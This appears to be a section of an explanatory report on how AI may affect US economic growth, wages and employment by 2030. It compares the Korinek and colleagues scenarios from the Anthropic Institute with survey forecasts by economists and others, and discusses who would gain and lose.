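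### What output figures would miss

Gross domestic product, the usual measure of output, counts goods and services mainly at the prices people pay, so it is a poor guide to the benefits of something that becomes almost free. Suppose a family that could never afford a private tutor at $50 an hour gets unlimited lessons from an AI for $20 a month. The lessons might be worth hundreds of dollars a month to the family, but it spends only $20. If another family replaces a weekly lesson from a tutor with the AI, its spending falls from about $200 a month to $20, although its children get far more teaching.

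Statisticians can correct for part of this by treating the AI lesson as a cheaper version of the old one. They have more trouble with services that nobody could buy before, because there is no earlier price to compare with. Output figures can also make AI look more useful than it is, because building a data centre adds to output even if nobody ever finds a good use for it.

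## What growth do economists expect by 2030?

Most economists expect AI to add far less to growth by 2030 than models of explosive growth allow. Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) surveyed economists for *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* and found a median forecast of 2.5 per cent annual US economic growth over 2025–2029, or 3.3 per cent if AI progress was rapid. In the most extreme scenario from Korinek and colleagues, growth reaches 15 per cent a year. Part of this gap arises because the figures cover different periods, and most of the rest comes from disagreement about how quickly employers will start using capable AI.

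### How the Anthropic scenarios work

The Anthropic Institute, part of the AI company Anthropic, published the scenarios in September 2026. Korinek and colleagues divide US jobs into cognitive occupations and all others. The cognitive group covers management, professional, sales and office jobs, which employ 62 per cent of workers. That is far more than the 37 per cent whose jobs could be done from home, because the group also includes nurses and shop assistants. In the scenarios, AI directly affects only the tasks of the cognitive group. It affects other workers indirectly, through their wages and competition for their jobs.

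The middle scenario, "substantial change", is a convenient one for following the calculation:

1. **The amount of work.** By 2030 AI can help with or take over 30 per cent of all US work, and people use it for 40 per cent of that. AI is therefore involved in 12 per cent of all work.

2. **The saving.** AI makes this work 57 per cent more productive, which is 0.45 as a natural logarithm. Labour receives 60 per cent of national income, so productivity across the economy rises by about 0.6 × 0.12 × 0.45, or 3.2 per cent.

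3. **Investment.** In three-quarters of this work AI replaces the worker entirely, so spending moves from wages to machines and data centres. Higher returns attract investment, and the capital stock ends up 13.8 per cent larger than it would be without AI. The extra capital brings the total gain in output to 8.3 per cent.

4. **Wages and layoffs.** Firms need fewer cognitive workers, so their pay falls relative to everyone else's. It falls slowly, closing half the gap to its new level each year, and in the meantime firms lay people off.

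5. **New jobs.** Laid-off office workers can look for other kinds of work, but an hour spent searching there is only 8 per cent as effective as an hour spent looking for another office job. Unemployment rises until the other occupations have taken on enough people.

The three scenarios use the same equations with different inputs:

| | Mid-2026 | Modest, 2030 | Substantial, 2030 | Extreme, 2030 |
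|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of all work that AI can affect | 14% | 20% | 30% | 50% |
| Share of that work done with AI | 10% | 20% | 40% | 60% |
| Share of all work done with AI | 1.4% | 4% | 12% | 30% |
| Productivity gain on that work | 35–57% | 35% | 57% | 123% |
| Share of it that AI does alone | – | 50% | 75% | 90% |
| New human tasks for every 100 automated | – | 50 | 25 | 0 |
| Effectiveness of searching outside cognitive work | 17% | 17% | 8% | 4% |

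The 14 per cent for mid-2026 comes from Anthropic's data on how people use Claude. Korinek and colleagues chose the 10 per cent after looking at Census Bureau surveys, which show that more than 10 per cent of firms use AI, but only for some of their tasks. The figures for 2030 are assumptions.

These are the results for the start of 2030. The "no-AI path" is an economy that grows by 2 per cent a year.

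| | No AI | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Output above the no-AI path | 0% | 1.6% | 8.3% | 32.4% |
| Growth over the previous year | 2.0% | 2.4% | 5.4% | 15.4% |
| Labour share of income | 60.0% | 59.4% | 56.1% | 45.2% |
| Cognitive wages, compared with no AI | 0% | +0.4% | −0.3% | −11.5% |
| Other wages, compared with no AI | 0% | +1.1% | +5.9% | +33.6% |
| Cognitive employment since mid-2026 | 0% | −0.5% | −3.9% | −21.5% |
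| Unemployment, cognitive workers | 2.9% | 2.9% | 4.5% | 17.9% |
| Unemployment, all workers | 3.8% | 3.9% | 4.6% | 11.9% |

### Why the extreme scenario is so different

The modest scenario's effect on output is close to Acemoglu's estimate. The extreme scenario's effect is about 20 times the modest scenario's, because it assumes higher values for three inputs that are multiplied together. In the extreme scenario, AI can do 2.5 times as much work, is used for three times the share of that work, and brings 2.7 times the gain where it is used (measured in logarithms).

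Almost all the difference between the scenarios appears after 2027. The 15.4 per cent is growth in the year to January 2030. Growth in the extreme scenario averages about 10 per cent a year over the three and a half years from mid-2026.

To get there, the share of US work done with AI has to rise from 1.4 to 30 per cent in those three and a half years, doubling every nine or ten months. AI's time horizon has grown faster than that, but the share also depends on how quickly firms adopt AI.

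Even the extreme scenario falls well short of a world with cheap drop-in remote workers. In that scenario, AI does 30 per cent of work, close to the 34 per cent of tasks that Barnett counts as remote, but the cost of that work falls by only 55 per cent. If AI did the work at no cost and every displaced worker had found a new job, output would be about 90 per cent above the no-AI path under the paper's formulas, almost the same as in Barnett's cautious case. Both calculations use an elasticity of 0.5. The scenario is therefore extreme for 2030, but it isn't an upper limit on what AI could eventually do.

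### What the scenarios leave out

Korinek and colleagues don't assign probabilities to the three scenarios and write that none can yet be ruled out. They also leave out rapid progress in robotics, which is the main reason they stop at 2030.

AI's effect on research barely affects the results. In the extreme scenario, faster research raises the stock of useful ideas by only 0.6 per cent by 2030. New ideas in the model make workers more productive, but they don't automate any further tasks. Any self-improvement by AI has to be included in the assumed gain per task. The results can't test the forecasts of explosive growth because the model leaves out the feedback loop behind those forecasts.

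Other omissions make the scenarios understate the harm to workers. Laid-off people don't cut their spending in the model, so one round of layoffs never causes another. The model also has no stock market crash, and its governments don't respond to the upheaval with new laws or benefits. People who change occupation immediately earn the going wage in their new one, but in reality they often take a large pay cut.

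Anthropic sells AI and benefits if people believe that AI will transform the economy. That is a reason to be careful about the inputs, especially the choice of what to call "modest" and "extreme". This interest matters less for the calculation, because the equations are public and anyone can change the main inputs in an online version. Charles Jones, one of the co-authors, has also done work on weak links that suggests growth would accelerate slowly.

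### What the surveyed economists expect

Karger and colleagues ran their survey between October 2025 and February 2026, and the Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago published the results in March. They analysed answers from 69 economists, 52 AI experts from companies and policy institutes, 38 "superforecasters" with a record of unusually accurate predictions, and 401 members of the public. The survey took eight hours on average to complete. Few of the 4,866 experts they invited took part, and the economists who did were younger and more often European than those who didn't. Correcting for this hardly changed the results.

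Each person gave probabilities for three descriptions of AI at the end of 2030:

- **Slow progress.** AI can do half of the freelance software jobs that take an experienced person a day. It can write a literature review as well as a capable PhD student.
- **Moderate progress.** AI can do almost all freelance software jobs that take five days. Robots wash dishes as quickly as people, and driverless taxis can go anywhere a person can drive.
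- **Rapid progress.** AI surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks. It outperforms every freelance programmer, paralegal and clerical worker, and robots can help in any home or factory.

An ability counted only if AI could do the work as cheaply and reliably as people do today. The descriptions did not specify how many employers would use the AI.

| | Economists | AI experts | Superforecasters | Public |
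|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average probability of slow progress | 39% | 38% | 45% | 41% |
| Average probability of moderate progress | 47% | 46% | 42% | 41% |
| Average probability of rapid progress | 14% | 16% | 13% | 18% |
| Median growth forecast, 2025–2029 | 2.5% | 2.5% | 2.5% | 2.4% |
| The same, given rapid progress | 3.3% | 3.7% | 3.7% | 3.5% |
| Median growth forecast, 2045–2049 | 2.5% | 3.0% | 2.5% | 2.8% |
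| The same, given rapid progress | 3.5% | 5.3% | 4.0% | 4.5% |

The probabilities already look dated, because AI is near the slow scenario's standard for software four years early. GPT-6 Astra's 50 per cent time horizon is about a working week, although OpenAI's agents still fail at most real tasks of four to eight hours.

Economists also expect a smaller share of American adults to have or seek work. In January 2025, the share was 62.6 per cent. The median forecast for the start of 2030 is 61.0 per cent, or 59.3 per cent if AI progresses rapidly. For 2050, the forecasts are 58.3 and 55.0 per cent. Much of the decline comes from an ageing population, but Karger and colleagues attribute roughly half of the decline under rapid progress, or about 10 million jobs by 2050, to AI. Unemployment changes little in these forecasts. Under rapid progress it is 6 per cent in 2030, half the rate in the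 extreme scenario.

### Why rapid progress changes the forecasts so little

Economists forecast less growth than the extreme scenario, but not because they were picturing weaker AI. The survey's rapid scenario includes robots that can work in any factory, while the Anthropic scenarios include no advances in robotics.

The dates explain much of why the economists' growth forecast is not higher. The forecast is an average for 2025–2029, while the rapid scenario describes AI at the end of 2030, so most of those years would pass before the AI existed. Averaged over the same five years, growth in the Anthropic scenarios is about 2.3 per cent a year in the modest scenario, 3.7 per cent in the substantial and 7.9 per cent in the extreme. The economists' 3.3 per cent is therefore only a little below the substantial scenario.

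Average growth of 3.3 per cent over 2025–2029 is also less modest than it seems. If growth averages 2.3 per cent over the first three years, it would have to reach 4.8 per cent in both 2028 and 2029. The US economy didn't grow that fast even in 1999, the best year of the dot-com boom.

Economists most often gave slow adoption as the reason. Several compared AI with electricity, cars and personal computers. If AI progresses rapidly, they expect generative AI to assist with 24 per cent of working hours in 2030. In the extreme scenario, AI is involved in 30 per cent of all work and does nine-tenths of that work alone. Economists also mentioned shortages of energy and chips, trade wars, falling immigration and the risk of social unrest.

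The forecast for 2045–2049 is hard to explain by either the dates or slow adoption. By then AI and robots that surpass people at most tasks would have been available for about 15 years, yet economists expect growth of just 3.5 per cent. An expected boom in the 2030s that ends by 2045 is also an unlikely explanation, given their forecasts of household income. They expect the median US household to earn $100,000 in 2050 if progress is rapid, compared with about $93,000 overall, after adjusting for inflation. A large boom would leave the typical household much richer than that, unless nearly all the gains went to the owners of capital.

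Some respondents may have stayed close to past growth rates, which the survey displayed next to each question, as Karger and colleagues acknowledge. A different survey gives this explanation some support. In August 2026, Korinek and colleagues asked 10,980 US adults what AI will be able to do by 2030, how much people will use it and how much time it will save. They ran each complete set of answers through their model, and the median result was growth of 5.3 per cent in the year to January 2030, almost the same as in the substantial scenario. Yet the members of the public who forecast growth directly for Karger and colleagues expected an average of 2.4 per cent. People's growth forecasts may not reflect their beliefs about AI. The model could also overestimate how much the use of AI raises output.

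Economists' growth forecasts also hardly changed when they thought rapid AI progress was more likely. Another panel answered a shorter version of the survey in February 2026. Its median economist gave rapid progress a 20 per cent chance, twice the median in the main survey, but expected growth of only 3.0 per cent if it happened.

Karger and colleagues conclude that the economists disagree more about economics than about AI. About 79 per cent of the variation in the forecasts for 2030 came from each person's own uncertainty about growth at a given level of AI progress, and 16 per cent came from disagreement about growth between people who assumed the same level. Disagreement about the likelihood of rapid progress accounted for only 0.3 per cent. However, "rapid" covers everything from AI that just meets the description to superintelligence, so people who chose the same label may have had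 different AI in mind. The result is also weak evidence about the dispute between economists and the most optimistic staff at AI companies, because the survey may not have captured those staff's views.

The economists have good reasons to expect modest growth before 2030, but their forecast of 3.5 per cent for the late 2040s is much harder to defend. If machines could do most work as cheaply as people, growth would exceed that unless something other than a shortage of workers held it back, such as energy, regulation or customers who insist on dealing with people.

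### Other economists, banks and investors

Some economists expect very capable AI but reject forecasts of 10 per cent growth. In *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*, Moll and Imas (2026) describe themselves as extremely bullish and think an explosion in AI's abilities has already begun. But they call growth above 10 per cent "extremely unlikely" in the next 10 to 15 years and suggest 4 to 5 per cent, about twice the current rate, as a more reasonable baseline.

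More conventional estimates of AI's own contribution are much lower. Karger and colleagues cite the Penn Wharton Budget Model, a group that analyses the US budget and economy. In September 2025 it projected that AI would raise US output by 1.5 per cent by 2035 and 3.7 per cent by 2075. The OECD's estimate is higher. It estimates that AI would add 0.4 to 1.3 percentage points to annual labour productivity growth for ten years in the countries most exposed to AI.

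Banks don't expect US growth to speed up in the near future. The Business Times' *Wall Street sees US growth slowing in 2027 as AI boom fades* puts their forecasts at 1.9 to 2.5 per cent for 2027, down from 2.6 per cent in 2026. The forecasts cover total growth, and AI affects them mostly through spending on data centres, which the banks expect to rise more slowly. David Mericle of Goldman Sachs doesn't expect AI to displace workers faster until at least 2028.

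Economists are more hopeful about the longer term. In a Financial Times survey of 94 economists, 54 per cent said that many or nearly all G20 countries would gain significantly from AI within ten years, according to Búsqueda's *La economía mundial se encamina a un auge impulsado por IA*.

At the high end, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark argues that US output could reach $44 trillion by 2030, according to EconoTimes' *Clark Says AI Could Lift U.S. GDP to $44 Trillion by 2030* (2026). Output was about $30 trillion in 2025, so this is roughly the extreme scenario. EconoTimes' *AI Economy Roundup Spotlights 15% GDP Per Capita Bet and Growth Outlook* (2026) describes a bet on whether US output per person will rise by 15 per cent in a single year by the end of 2033. The economics blogger Arnold Kling reads the odds as four to one against, which implies a probability of about 20 per cent, but one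 private bet is weak evidence of what investors believe.

Long-term interest rates could in principle provide more evidence of the growth people expect. People who expect to be much richer in ten years have less reason to save and more reason to borrow, which pushes rates up. Korinek and colleagues leave this effect out of their model, which puts the return on capital at 6.5 per cent without AI and 8.3 per cent in their extreme scenario. They note that the effect could raise the return well above 8.3 per cent. But rates also rise for reasons unrelated to AI. For example, the increases that most Wall Street economists expect from the Federal Reserve over the next four months are a response to inflation.

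### Who would gain and who would lose

In the extreme scenario, workers as a group receive almost none of the extra output. The table shows who gets the income for every $100 the economy would have produced without AI. The figures are rounded.

| | Without AI | Extreme scenario |
|---|---|---|
| Workers in cognitive occupations | $37 | $26 |
| Workers in other occupations | $23 | $34 |
| Owners of capital | $40 | $73 |

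Bricklayers and care workers earn more because their work is scarce, as in Barnett's cautious case. They gain roughly as much pay as cognitive workers lose, so total labour income stays about where it would have been without AI. All the growth goes to the owners of capital. Some workers own capital too, for instance through their pensions, but the richest tenth of US households already own about 71 per cent of the country's wealth.

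Cognitive workers could face lower pay, unemployment or both. In the extreme scenario, if pay adjusted immediately, cognitive wages would be 42 per cent below the no-AI path, but only 2.6 per cent of cognitive workers would be unemployed. If pay hardly adjusted, wages would be slightly above that path, but 24 per cent of these workers would be unemployed.

Korinek and colleagues estimate that a transfer of about 9 per cent of output would keep cognitive workers' income where it would have been without AI. Social Security and Medicare together cost about the same share of output. In the table, cognitive workers lose between $11 and $12, which is about 9 per cent of the $132 the economy now produces. After the transfer, about $21 of the extra $32 would remain for everyone else.

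The estimate is rough. It overstates the loss by counting all the pay that disappears from cognitive occupations, even though in the model about one in 20 workers has moved to a higher-paid occupation by 2030. But the model also starts everyone at the same wage, which understates the loss because jobs that people can do from home actually pay better than average.

Compensation would be much harder to afford if AI replaced many people while saving little money. Korinek and colleagues model a case in which AI spreads and saves as much as in the substantial scenario, but displaces workers as severely as in the extreme one, and investors are slow to supply more capital. Output is 7.2 per cent higher than it would be without AI, and compensating cognitive workers would take 84 per cent of that gain.

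Pay depends heavily on the supply of capital. In the extreme scenario, average wages are 9 per cent below the no-AI path if capital is slow to expand, and 30 per cent above it if investors supply as much as firms want at the usual return. Standard economic models assume that capital expands this way in the long run, so that workers eventually receive the gains, but there would be little time for that by 2030.

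The economists surveyed by Karger and colleagues expect a similar change in who receives income, but over a much longer period. They forecast that if AI progresses rapidly, the labour share will fall from 55 per cent in 2025 to 52 per cent in 2030 and 45 per cent in 2050. They use a different measure, which starts lower. They also expect the richest tenth to own 80 per cent of wealth by 2050, the highest level since the late 1930s.

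Only 37 per cent of the economists support paying every adult $1,000 a month, compared with 48 per cent of the public. The payments would cost roughly a tenth of US output, about the same as the transfer that Korinek and colleagues describe. More of the economists, 72 per cent, support retraining. In the extreme scenario, retraining could greatly reduce unemployment but would do much less to change how income is divided. Even if every displaced worker had already found a new job, under the paper's formulas, output would be about 43 per cent above the no-AI path and wages only about 7 per cent above it.
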